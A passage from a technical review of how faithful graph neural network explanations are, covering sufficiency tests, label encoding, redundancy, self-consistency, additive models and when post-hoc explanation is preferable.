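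EST still missed about half the planted explanations for coloured nodes, probably because random removal rarely overturns a large majority. With three red nodes and two blue ones, nearly one sample in five has a blue majority, so 50 samples will almost certainly include one. With 60 red nodes and 20 blue ones, we expect a blue majority only once or twice in a million samples. Taking more samples raised the rejection rate to about 65%, but a search that deliberately removed red nodes would find a blue majority much sooner.

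EST can also give false alarms, because the network may respond oddly to unfamiliar graphs, a problem that also affects fidelity scores. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject a good explanation than approve a misleading one. In the two datasets they checked, EST rejected 1% to 7% of the sufficient explanations across three types of network. The rate could be higher for networks that respond more erratically to fragments.

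Like robust fidelity, EST doesn't detect redundancy, so the whole graph always passes as its own explanation. Passing also doesn't show that the network ignored everything outside the explanation. In our five-node graph, two red nodes guarantee the answer "red", because the two blue nodes can at most tie with them. An explanation consisting of two red nodes would therefore pass, even though the extractor had counted all five nodes.

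### What training produced without planted explanations

Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks with their usual objectives and applied EST to the results. The descriptions in the last column come from the runs they illustrate.

| Graphs | Network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | One red node or one blue node |
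| | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | The violet node for "red", one blue node for "blue" |
| | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | The green and violet nodes for "red", nothing for "blue" |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit and some background |
| | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | Mostly common atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen |
| | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | Mostly common atoms, such as carbon and hydrogen |
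| Sentiment | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole graph |
| | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation and common function words |
| | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |

Neither GSAT nor SMGNN was consistently good or bad. EST rejected almost all of SMGNN's explanations for digits but very few of its explanations for sentiment, where SMGNN highlighted words that could plausibly have decided the answer. GSAT's perfect result on sentiment is uninformative because it returned the whole graph. Its result on digits is more convincing, because the explanations agreed fairly well with the digit itself (an AUC of 82.5 out of 100) and EST rejected only 2.4% of them.

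SMGNN's explanations on the coloured nodes show that a code doesn't need one node per class. A non-empty explanation for "red" and an empty one for "blue" are enough to separate two classes, although the theorem rules out empty explanations.

None of these networks had planted explanations, but some used unusual settings. Azzolin and colleagues tuned SMGNN and DIR to produce small explanations wherever this didn't reduce accuracy much. For the digits, they made SMGNN's size penalty 100 times larger than in their standard training, and for the coloured nodes they set DIR to keep 1% of each graph instead of 50%. The clearest signs of label encoding (green and violet nodes, background patches and punctuation) all came from networks tuned in this way. GSAT kept its standard settings, and its rejected explanations look incomplete rather than arbitrary. For example, a single red node is relevant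 to a red majority, though it doesn't show that the network counted nodes.

The 99.5% figure is also hard to interpret because, in some of SMGNN's runs on digits, every node's score was too low to count as part of the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores within each graph before selecting nodes. But the classifier receives every node, weighted by its original score, so it may have used a faint version of the whole digit. The background patches were clearly not enough to determine the answer, as EST showed, but we can't tell from this result alone whether the extractor was using them as a code.

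### Why a frozen network cannot learn the code

Label encoding works only if the classifier has learned to read the code. A post-hoc explainer may well have enough information to write such a code. PGExplainer, for example, reads the network's hidden vectors, so it could work out the network's answer before choosing any edges. But the network it explains is frozen, so training the explainer cannot teach the network that a violet node means "blue". Jethani and colleagues make the same point about their own method, in which the predictor trains independently of the selector and so cannot learn to read its choices. They worked with images and tabular data, but the argument does not depend on the type of data. The separation between explainer and network, which critics of post-hoc explainers complain about, is an advantage in this respect.

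The protection is incomplete, because a frozen network already has some response to every fragment, and an explainer may be able to exploit one of those responses. Suppose the frozen network counts red and blue nodes and answers "red" in a tie. It answers "red" when given only the violet node, so the explainer can't use that node to signal "blue" and has to include at least one blue node. But the green node alone also produces "red", which is the correct answer for every graph with a red majority. An explainer that penalises size could therefore present the green node as the reason for every "red" and one blue node as the reason for every "blue", and still reproduce the network's answers perfectly. The green node is unused structure, since the frozen network counts only red and blue nodes. The two-edge path led to a misleading explanation in much the same way.

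EST could expose the green node here too, since it needs only the network's predictions. Removing enough red nodes would change the prediction while the green node stayed in place.

A post-hoc method loses the protection altogether if it trains a new network on its selections. L2X was designed to explain predictions, but it trains a new predictor alongside its selector, and that predictor learned the one-pixel code. STORE could have a similar weakness, because its retrained copy of the network could learn to use the edge weights, which depend on the explainer's selections. Nobody appears to have tested for this.

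Self-explainable networks could also train the predictor independently of the selector. Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, does this by training its predictor on random subsets of the input. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and the evaluator could classify 86.7% of them correctly from the pixels REAL-X selected, compared with 11.4% for L2X. Azzolin and colleagues doubt that this would work for many graph tasks, because random deletion can change the correct label. If we remove two of the three red nodes from our example, the graph has a blue majority, but the predictor would still be trained on the label "red".

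## Do self-explainable networks give stable and complete explanations?

A self-explainable network that doesn't encode the label can still omit part of what it used from its explanation, or give a different explanation after retraining. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues tested four self-explainable networks in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023). GISST penalises the size of its explanations. The other three, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare the input with learned prototypes.

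Christiansen and colleagues ran each network on its explanation alone, then on the graph without the explanation, and counted how often the answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. For comparison, they did the same with random subgraphs of the same size. The table gives some of the results as percentages, averaged over five training runs. BBBP is a set of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood. Graphs in BAMultiShapes contain combinations of three motifs.

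| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Answers changed, explanation kept alone (lower is better) | Same, random subgraph | Answers changed, explanation removed (higher is better) | Same, random subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | GISST | 87 | 29 | 21 | 16 | 20 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 86 | 7 | 20 | 33 | 22 |
| BA-2Motifs | GISST | 98 | 14 | 32 | 51 | 52 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+P | 100 | 59 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
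| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+T | 98 | 21 | 57 | 58 | 56 |
| BAMultiShapes | PIGNN+P | 96 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

No network did well on every dataset. PIGNN+P had the best explanations on BBBP and the worst on BA-2Motifs, where it classified every graph correctly but removing its explanation changed only 1% of its predictions. The explanations evidently missed parts of the graphs that the network relied on. The unfamiliarity of the reduced graphs can't easily account for the 1% figure, because the network still classified nearly all of them correctly.

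Some of the other figures are harder to interpret. Random subgraphs changed PIGNN+P's predictions on exactly half the BA-2Motifs graphs in every run, as we would expect if the network gave every random subgraph the same label. GISST's explanations on BBBP did worse than random subgraphs on average, but the 29% figure has a standard deviation of 25 points.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the prototype-based networks fail because they translate prototype matches into nodes and edges inexactly. The prediction does depend on the prototypes, but the network needs this translation to show a match to a user. The explanation may therefore be exact about the prototypes but wrong about the nodes and edges.

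### What strict faithfulness costs

The two tests correspond to two requirements. An explanation is sufficient if changes to the rest of the graph leave the prediction alone, and necessary if changes to the explanation alter it. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues examined both in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025). Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, use the same general notion, with $\Delta = 1$ if a change to the graph alters the predicted label and 0 if it doesn't:

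$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \exp(-\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside } R}[\Delta]), \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = 1 - \exp(-\mathbb{E}_{\text{inside } R}[\Delta])$$

The first average is over random changes to the graph outside the explanation $R$, and the second is over random changes to $R$. The overall faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is zero if either is zero.

Suppose a network outputs "yes" whenever a graph has at least one edge. On a triangle, a single edge is a sufficient explanation, but it isn't necessary, because the other two edges would still produce a "yes". Its faithfulness score is therefore zero. Only an explanation containing all three edges, the whole graph, scores above zero. Even that score is low. If the random changes drop each edge with probability one half, they remove all three one time in eight, so necessity is 0.12 and faithfulness is 0.21.

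Requiring strict sufficiency can be just as problematic. If a network's output probability shifts slightly whenever any edge changes, only the whole graph is enough to determine that probability exactly. Users must then either tolerate small changes in the output or accept the whole graph as the explanation.

### The smallest subgraph with the same label

Self-explainable networks are usually trained to give small explanations instead. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the losses of GISST, GSAT, LRI and GMT are lowest when the extractor returns the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the full graph. They call this a minimal explanation. The proof assumes that the classifier labels every graph correctly and that the extractor's scores are all at one extreme or the other. The prediction loss is then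 as low as possible, so the total loss can be reduced only by shrinking the explanation.

Minimal explanations work well if the label depends on whether a motif is present. If a network detects triangles, the smallest subgraph it labels "triangle" is a triangle. In logic, this explanation is called a prime implicant, meaning that it guarantees the label however much of the remaining graph we restore, and that removing any part of it would lose the guarantee. On a graph with two triangles, however, a minimal explanation includes only one, even if the network detected both.

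For other rules, minimal explanations can be the same for two networks that work differently. Suppose network A answers "yes" if the graph has at least one edge, and network B answers "yes" if no node is isolated. Both answer "yes" for a triangle. Both also answer "yes" for a single edge with its two end nodes, but not for anything smaller, so any one edge of the triangle is a minimal explanation for either network. The same is true of every graph on which both networks answer "yes", so a user couldn't tell from these explanations that the networks follow different rules.

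Prime implicants would show the difference. For network B, one edge of the triangle doesn't guarantee the answer, because restoring the third node without its edges would leave it isolated. The explanation must include two edges, which together reach all three nodes. For network A, one edge is still enough.

The explanations for Network B's "no" answers are even stranger. In a graph of three nodes, two of them joined by an edge, we would expect the explanation to be the isolated node. But any of the three can be the explanation, even one that has a neighbour in the actual graph, because a node shown without its neighbours is isolated.

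Azzolin and colleagues expect these results to apply to many post-hoc explainers, because methods such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also search for small subgraphs that preserve the answer. GNNExplainer's low recall in GraphMask's coloured-edge test supports this. Explanations of this kind are incomplete because the method seeks a minimal subgraph, not because the explainer is separate from the network.

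Prime implicants aren't a practical replacement because finding them can require checking the network on every subgraph, and they can be very large. For network B, their size grows with the number of nodes.

### Adding a rule to the subgraph

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues propose dual-channel networks, which combine a self-explainable GNN with a simple linear model. The linear model adds up the nodes' features without using edges, and a small network learns how to combine its output with the GNN's. The linear model can learn a rule such as "more red nodes than blue ones", which is hard to express well as a subgraph.

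On the red-and-blue task, the dual-channel version of GSAT was 100% accurate and relied only on the linear model, whose weights gave the correct rule. On a dataset where the label depends on both a cycle and having at least two red nodes, it used both channels, and removing either one lowered its accuracy from 100% to 50% or 60%. On a motif dataset, it used only the GNN. The linear model also helped when the number of nodes or the type of base graph changed. On one such test of the red-and-blue task, plain SMGNN was 85% accurate and the dual-channel version was 100% accurate.

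The results on real data were less impressive, with performance changing by about two points at most. On one of the shifted motif tests, adding the linear model lowered SMGNN's accuracy from 62% to 43%. On two real datasets, the channel that GISST-based networks relied on also varied with the random seed, with no loss of performance. Each network may have correctly shown what it used, but its explanation would be wrong for a network that relied on a different channel.

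### Redundant edges and retrained networks

Even a standard self-explainable network can give different explanations after retraining. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to redundancy, which arises when weak limits on an explanation's size let in irrelevant edges.

Suppose a graph has a six-edge house and 19 other edges, and the size penalty is loose enough to allow ten edges. Two networks might both keep the house and choose the other four edges at random. On average, they would share fewer than one of those four edges (4 × 4 / 19 = 0.84). Neither network would lose accuracy, so checking only the predictions would not reveal the disagreement.

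A stricter limit could remove the extra edges, but choosing one is difficult. The relevant part of a graph can vary in size, and developers usually choose the penalty by validation accuracy, which may barely change when the network keeps a few irrelevant edges. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example. On Mutagenicity, a set of molecules, a graph attention network with no size penalty gave edges an average score of 0.89 out of 1. Running the network on its explanations changed only 0.37% of its predictions, which would normally count as excellent fidelity, but the explanations had removed very little. SMGNN was more selective, with an average score of 0.20, but looked less faithful because its explanations changed 1.72% of predictions.

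The 2025 paper's remedy is to train several networks and combine their explanations. In our example, averaging over many networks would keep the house's edges at a score of 1 and give each remaining edge about 0.21. Tai and colleagues found that combining explanations reduced the harm from redundancy, but redundancy itself was hard to eliminate. The combined explanation is probably a better guide to what causes the label. But if a hospital uses only one of the networks, the combined explanation may leave out an edge that this network relied on.

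### Fractional weights

An edge's score can also be a poor measure of its effect. *How Interpretable are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GMT, identified an approximation fault in attention-based designs. If a score is the probability of keeping an edge, we should judge a set of scores by the network's average response over many sampled subgraphs. Attention-based designs instead run the network once on fractional edge weights, which is quicker but can give a different result.

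Suppose part of a network detects a pair of edges by adding their weights, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with 0. It returns 1 if both edges are present and 0 if either is missing. If each edge has a probability of 0.4, a sampled graph contains both 16% of the time, so the average response is 0.16. A single run with weights of 0.4 gives 0, because 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 is negative. A small increase in either weight still gives 0. Training on this run therefore gives the extractor no signal that the pair matters, but averaging over sampled graphs would provide one.

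Sampling during training doesn't remove the problem if the network uses fractional weights afterwards. Tai and colleagues note that most self-explainable networks do this, so their classifiers receive different explanations after training than during it.

### Giving the extractor its own explanation

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, propose a check that needs only one trained network. If we give the extractor its own explanation as a new input, it should return the same explanation. For an extractor $e$ that keeps or drops each edge outright and a classifier $g$, this guarantees that the explanation alone preserves the prediction:

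$$e(e(G)) = e(G) \;\Rightarrow\; f(e(G)) = g(e(e(G))) = g(e(G)) = f(G)$$

Tai and colleagues claim the converse, that an explanation which preserves the prediction must also be self-consistent. That doesn't follow, because an extractor could return a house with part of a tree on the first pass and only the house on the second, while the classifier predicted "house" both times.

Self-consistency also doesn't make an explanation complete. In the green-and-violet example of label encoding, an extractor given only the green node returns it again, so its explanation is self-consistent. An extractor that always keeps the whole graph is perfectly self-consistent too.

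Existing self-explainable networks fail the check, mostly on edges that the datasets label as unimportant. Tai and colleagues therefore add a second training stage. They freeze the encoder that computes the node vectors, then adjust the extractor and classifier to reduce the difference between the first and second explanations. They report better explanations on several benchmarks and more agreement between independently trained networks.

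*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises* attributes the failure to message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the vectors of its end nodes, and those vectors depend on messages from their neighbours. On the second pass, the first explanation has weakened some messages, so the vectors change and the scores may change too. For example, if a node has three neighbours and the first pass gives two of its edges a weight of 0.5, its weighted count of neighbours falls from 3 to 2.

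This doesn't explain why important edges are more stable. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network learns definite signals to keep some edges and drop others, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. They tested this on BA-2Motifs by checking whether an edge's score changed more when the scores of neighbouring edges did. Under a weak size penalty, this relationship was stronger for unimportant edges. As the penalty grew, it strengthened for important edges too, and at the highest setting it could be stronger for them than for unimportant ones. Accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81%, so limits on size can evidently be too strict as well as too loose.

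The correlation fits the hypothesis but isn't strong evidence for it. Neighbouring edges share a node, so their scores may change together for other reasons, and the experiment didn't identify the proposed signals independently. The accompanying theorem adds little. It gives a total score that is enough to cover all the edges with probability $q$. This total includes $\mu_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ for each edge whose score depends on its surroundings, where $\mu_c$ is the average score of such edges. With $\mu_c = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, that is 2 per edge, although no edge can score more than 1.

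### Removing unstable edges

Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct explanations. Their method, Self-Denoising, runs the extractor twice and lowers an edge's first score $m^{(1)}$ according to how much the second score $m^{(2)}$ differs from it:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

The number $\eta$ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.90 and then 0.40, while a relevant one scores 0.80 and then 0.78. With $\eta = 1$, their corrected scores are 0.45 and 0.78, so the relevant edge moves ahead.

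In tests with four kinds of network on four datasets, the correction improved agreement with the annotated edges every time, by up to 3.9 points of AUC. It added 4–6% to the running time, compared with about 400% for combining five networks. The effect on fidelity was mixed. On Mutagenicity, the share of predictions that changed when the network received only the explanation rose from 0.37% to 1.22% for the graph attention network, but fell from 1.72% to 1.28% for SMGNN.

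Tai and colleagues give more weight to the annotations, because fidelity scores suffer from distribution shift and favour redundant explanations. They also cite earlier checks that the annotations match how these networks make their decisions. But the correction is a problem for a design whose main attraction is that the explanation is the classifier's input. If the classifier received an unstable edge at a weight of 0.90, that edge may have affected the prediction, and lowering its score afterwards hides this. Running the classifier again on the corrected weights makes the explanation its input again, but the prediction may change. Tai and colleagues also retrained the classifier on corrected explanations. This raised accuracy by up to 8 points, but the explanations were then for a different network.

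One of the four designs, CAL, never had this connection. It scores edges as an explanation, but in use, a classifier that effectively receives the full graph makes the final prediction.

### Repeated explanation on shortcut data

*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also applies the extractor repeatedly, but it multiplies the scores from each pass and gives the product to the classifier, so the final explanation is still the classifier's input. An edge that scores 0.9 and then 0.8 ends with a weight of 0.72, and one that scores 0.6 and then 0.3 ends with 0.18.

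They tested this "self-reflection" with GSAT on Spurious-Motif, where the base graph is spuriously correlated with the label during training. The table shows the results with a GIN. The fine-tuned version adds training that encourages the passes to agree.

| | AUC, $b = 0.5$ | AUC, $b = 0.7$ | AUC, $b = 0.9$ | Accuracy, $b = 0.5$ | Accuracy, $b = 0.7$ | Accuracy, $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
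| GSAT | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
| With self-reflection | 80.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 53.4 | 47.9 | 44.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 84.4 | 84.0 | 80.1 | 54.1 | 49.2 | 42.5 |

The explanations matched the motif better at every level of bias, especially at 0.9, but prediction accuracy hardly changed. If the classifier had stopped using the shortcut and begun to recognise the motif, we would expect it to become more accurate. The GSAT figures also appear to be the ones Miao and colleagues published, so differences between training runs may account for part of the improvement in AUC.

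Cai and colleagues prove that their training problem always has an optimal solution that gives the same explanation on every pass. A consistent explanation can still be a bad one, since an extractor that always returns the tree is also consistent. Multiplying the scores from different passes seems to matter more, because repetition brought no consistent improvement when each pass replaced the previous scores. Multiplying two sets of scores ranks edges by a kind of average of the two passes, so the method may work for much the same reason that combining several networks does.

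The method did worse on some real molecules. With a GIN, self-reflection lowered the score on MolBACE from 73.8 to 68.3, and fine-tuning lowered it to 61.8. On the HIV molecules, the score rose from 77.6 to 96.9, which Cai and colleagues take as a sign that the network relied less on shortcuts. But the jump may come from reporting accuracy instead of AUC, the measure they say they used. Only about 3.5% of those molecules are active against HIV, so a network that classified every molecule as inactive would be about 96.5% accurate.

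## When is it better to explain an existing network than to build a self-explainable one?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, we should build models people can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the original, and writes that explanations "must be wrong". If the imitation matched the original on every input, we could use it instead. So if we still need the original, the imitation must differ from it somewhere, and users don't know where. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time differs from it in one case in ten, and Rudin concludes that users then can't trust either model.

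Rudin also points out that a model can imitate another model's predictions while using different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not race. Because race correlates with both, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica's model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too, though COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. That would be equivalent to a graph explainer reporting structure the network never used.

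The recidivism example is more persuasive than Rudin's general argument. We can explain the edge-counting network exactly by saying that it predicts "house" for any graph with at least six edges. Rudin would reply, fairly, that the network was therefore interpretable all along, but somebody still had to work out the rule after training. Her argument also applies best to methods that copy a whole model, such as LogiX, whose rules didn't match the network's prediction for about one NCI1 molecule in eight. GNNExplainer explains a single prediction, and its explanation can be true without reproducing the rest of the network. Post-hoc explanations can therefore be right, but users need some way to find out when they are wrong.

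### Two opaque networks joined by a subgraph

Rudin's alternative is a model with a restricted form, such as a short list of rules. Most self-explainable GNNs don't meet that standard. The extractor in GSAT or DIR is a GNN with many learned weights, and so is the classifier. A doctor who receives six highlighted bonds can't see why the extractor selected them or how the classifier used them.

Rudin makes the same complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image. Knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell us how the network uses it, and in her example the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical. She also objects that a post-hoc explainer gives developers two models to troubleshoot instead of one. But a self-explainable GNN also has two parts, and label encoding arises from how they interact.

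Her argument favours extractors that remove edges outright, since we then know exactly what the classifier received. But this doesn't show how the extractor chose which edges to remove.

### An additive network

A design closer to what Rudin recommends is the graph neural additive network (GNAN), which Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, built without an extractor or message passing. For a whole graph, GNAN adds up the score

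$$s(G) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\; \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right) \sum_k f_k(x_{jk})$$

and, for a yes-or-no question, a sigmoid turns it into a probability. Here $x_{jk}$ is feature $k$ of node $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of nodes at that same distance from $i$. The functions $\rho$ and $f_k$ are small neural networks, but each takes a single number as input, so we can plot its output as a curve. The curves together are the entire model.

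If every node has the same feature, GNAN gives the house and the ring the same score. Every node in either shape has others one and two steps away but none further, and dividing by $n_{ij}$ removes any difference in the number of nodes at each distance. GNAN can separate the shapes if we supply each node's number of neighbours as its feature. One solution has $\rho = 1$ at distance zero, $\rho = 0$ everywhere else and $f(x) = x - 2.2$, which gives the house a score of 1 and the ring a score of −1. These two curves show that the model adds up neighbour counts, whereas a highlighted subgraph would suggest that it recognises a shape.

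On the Mutagenicity molecules, where the only features are 14 atom types, the whole model can be shown in full with one figure and a constant of −5.67. Calcium, sodium and lithium raise the predicted chance that a molecule is mutagenic, and nitrogen and phosphorus lower it slightly. A chemist could immediately spot any effect they knew to be wrong.

The figure also helps to check the paper's interpretation. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show a molecule in which an NO₂ group is relatively important to the prediction, and they note that this agrees with the known chemistry. But in GNAN an atom's contribution depends on its own type and position, not on the types of its neighbours. The model therefore can't recognise a nitrogen with two oxygens attached, even though highlighting the group makes it look as if it does. Its curve for nitrogen is also slightly negative.

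Models become harder to read as the number of features grows. The model for PubMed, a network of papers on diabetes, has a curve for each of 500 words and each of three classes, but the main figure shows only nine of the words.

GNAN came first or second on 9 of 13 tasks in a comparison with six other networks. Its accuracy was well below the best network's on NCI1 (76.9% against 80.5%) and close to it on Mutagenicity (72.2% against 73.1%). The Mutagenicity result may understate the gap, because the GIN in that test scored only 69.4%, while the GINs in the GSAT experiment were about 90% accurate on what appears to be the same set of molecules, split differently. GNAN is worth trying first on a new problem, but an organisation should compare it with the strongest network it can train.

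### The network already in use

Nekka and colleagues give three reasons for explaining the StrGNN detector post hoc, without changing it. First, users often have trained models that they cannot retrain. Second, joint training combines two goals, detection and explanation, that may conflict. Third, the same explainer design can be adapted to other detectors with a similar structure.

Their explainer multiplies StrGNN's messages by mask values, so setting every value to 1 leaves StrGNN's calculation unchanged. The detector's AUC was 0.8750 with and without the explainer, and no edge's score changed by more than about one part in ten million, which is rounding error. Any explainer that leaves the network frozen can preserve its output in the same way. The accuracy figures and the explanations therefore describe the same network, but this doesn't show that the explanations are right, and part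 of this explainer's ranking stayed the same when they randomised StrGNN's weights.

The argument about conflicting goals is weaker. Nekka and colleagues say that self-explaining detectors typically lose some accuracy, but GSAT lost little or none on the HIV molecules, and SES became more accurate. *SEASONED* also credits joint training with letting its detector perform about as well with 50 training contracts as with more than 1,000. If that result holds up, it is a good reason to build a self-explainable detector when labelled examples are scarce, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know why an existing detector raised an alarm.

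An auditor has the strongest reason to prefer post-hoc explanation. If a bank's network has refused a loan, training a self-explainable replacement doesn't show why the original network refused it.

Rudin's favourite example of a readable model predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. That is a strong argument for replacing COMPAS. But a defendant whom COMPAS has already rated as high-risk can't learn the reason from the three rules, and anyone who read them as an explanation of COMPAS would repeat the mistake that Rudin attributes to ProPublica.

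Auditors also need to make sure they have the right version of the network. Before taking measurements, Nekka and colleagues repaired five faults in the published StrGNN code, one of which scrambled the time steps the network received. The repairs were sensible for their study, but an organisation that had trained its detector with the original code would have a different network, and explanations of the repaired version would hide a fault the organisation needed to know about.

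An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still be useful for debugging, because a developer can test what it suggests. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicates the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She says a readable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed this. A developer who suspected the word could cover it and rerun the network.

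### Fine-tuning the existing network

An organisation can also fine-tune its trained network into a self-explainable one, as Miao and colleagues did with GSAT. This is attractive if the organisation can retrain its network and intends to use the new version, since fine-tuning keeps much of what the original learned. For an audit of past decisions, it has the same drawback as a replacement, because the weights change, and in the GSAT experiment some predictions changed too.

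Even if the two networks make the same predictions, they could rely on different structures that usually occur together, as with STORE's retrained copy. An auditor should therefore also compare their predictions after making the same change to the graph for both, such as moving a house from a tree to a ladder. If the predictions then differ, the new network's explanations can't be used to explain the old one.

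### A search for new antibiotics

Scientists may care more about what they can learn from a network than about the network itself. *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises a study that used post-hoc explanations to look for drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and sepsis.

They first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacteria from growing and which killed three types of human cell. They trained GNNs on these results and used them to predict the effects of 12,076,365 other compounds. After filtering for high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, novelty and suitability as drugs, they had 3,646 left.

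To find out which parts of the molecules were behind the high scores, Wong, Collins and their team ran a search on 380 compounds that repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and runs the network on what remains. If a small substructure still gets a large share of the original score, the search reports it as a "rationale". A rationale that appears in several compounds suggests a structural class, which is more useful to a chemist than a list of separate hits.

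According to Wong and colleagues' abstract, the team tested 283 compounds, and the active ones were disproportionately likely to belong to the classes that the rationales had suggested. One class worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and a compound from that class reduced skin and thigh infections in mice. Laboratory tests also indicated that the compounds disrupt the pH gradient across the bacterial membrane. The networks could not have revealed this mechanism, because they had learned only from chemical structures and test results.

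These tests are good evidence about chemistry, but they don't establish how the networks reached their predictions. Suppose the active compounds in the training data nearly always contained both a ring that killed bacteria and a chlorine atom that did nothing, and the network relied on the chlorine. The search might return the ring because the network responded oddly to that fragment. Laboratory tests would then confirm the ring's effect, even though the explanation was wrong about the network. If the search instead correctly returned the chlorine, the explanation would be faithful to the network, but new compounds chosen for their chlorine would fail the laboratory tests.

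The search provides some evidence about the network, since the rationale scores highly on its own, but that evidence depends on how the network responds to fragments. Fragments may be less of a problem here than in other studies, because the training compounds included some as light as 40 daltons, about the mass of three carbon atoms. A more direct test would replace the rationale in each full molecule with a different, chemically possible group and check whether the predicted activity fell. The drug search could succeed without that test, because the researchers could check the compounds directly.

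### Choosing by purpose

An organisation without an existing network can choose a readable model if one is accurate enough. If it needs a message-passing network, a self-explainable design is a reasonable option, but its explanations need as much testing as a post-hoc explainer's. The extension sufficiency test (EST) works for both.

| Purpose | Property the explanation must have | Check to run | Usual choice |
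|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of past decisions | It matches what the deployed network used. | Run EST on the exact version that made the decisions, then alter the reported structure in realistic graphs and see whether the decision changes. | Post-hoc explanation |
| Debugging | It matches what the network used, even when that makes no sense to an expert. | Change the suspected shortcut and nothing else, and see whether the network's errors change. | Post-hoc explanation of the faulty network |
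| Scientific discovery | It matches the cause in the world. | Test new cases in the laboratory, including near-identical ones with and without the structure. | Either, if laboratory tests are affordable |
| New deployment | It matches what the new network uses and is complete enough for its users to act on. | Compare accuracy with a strong ordinary network, run EST, and retrain with several seeds to see whether the explanations change. | An additive model if it is accurate enough, otherwise a self-explainable GNN or a post-hoc explainer that passes the same tests |
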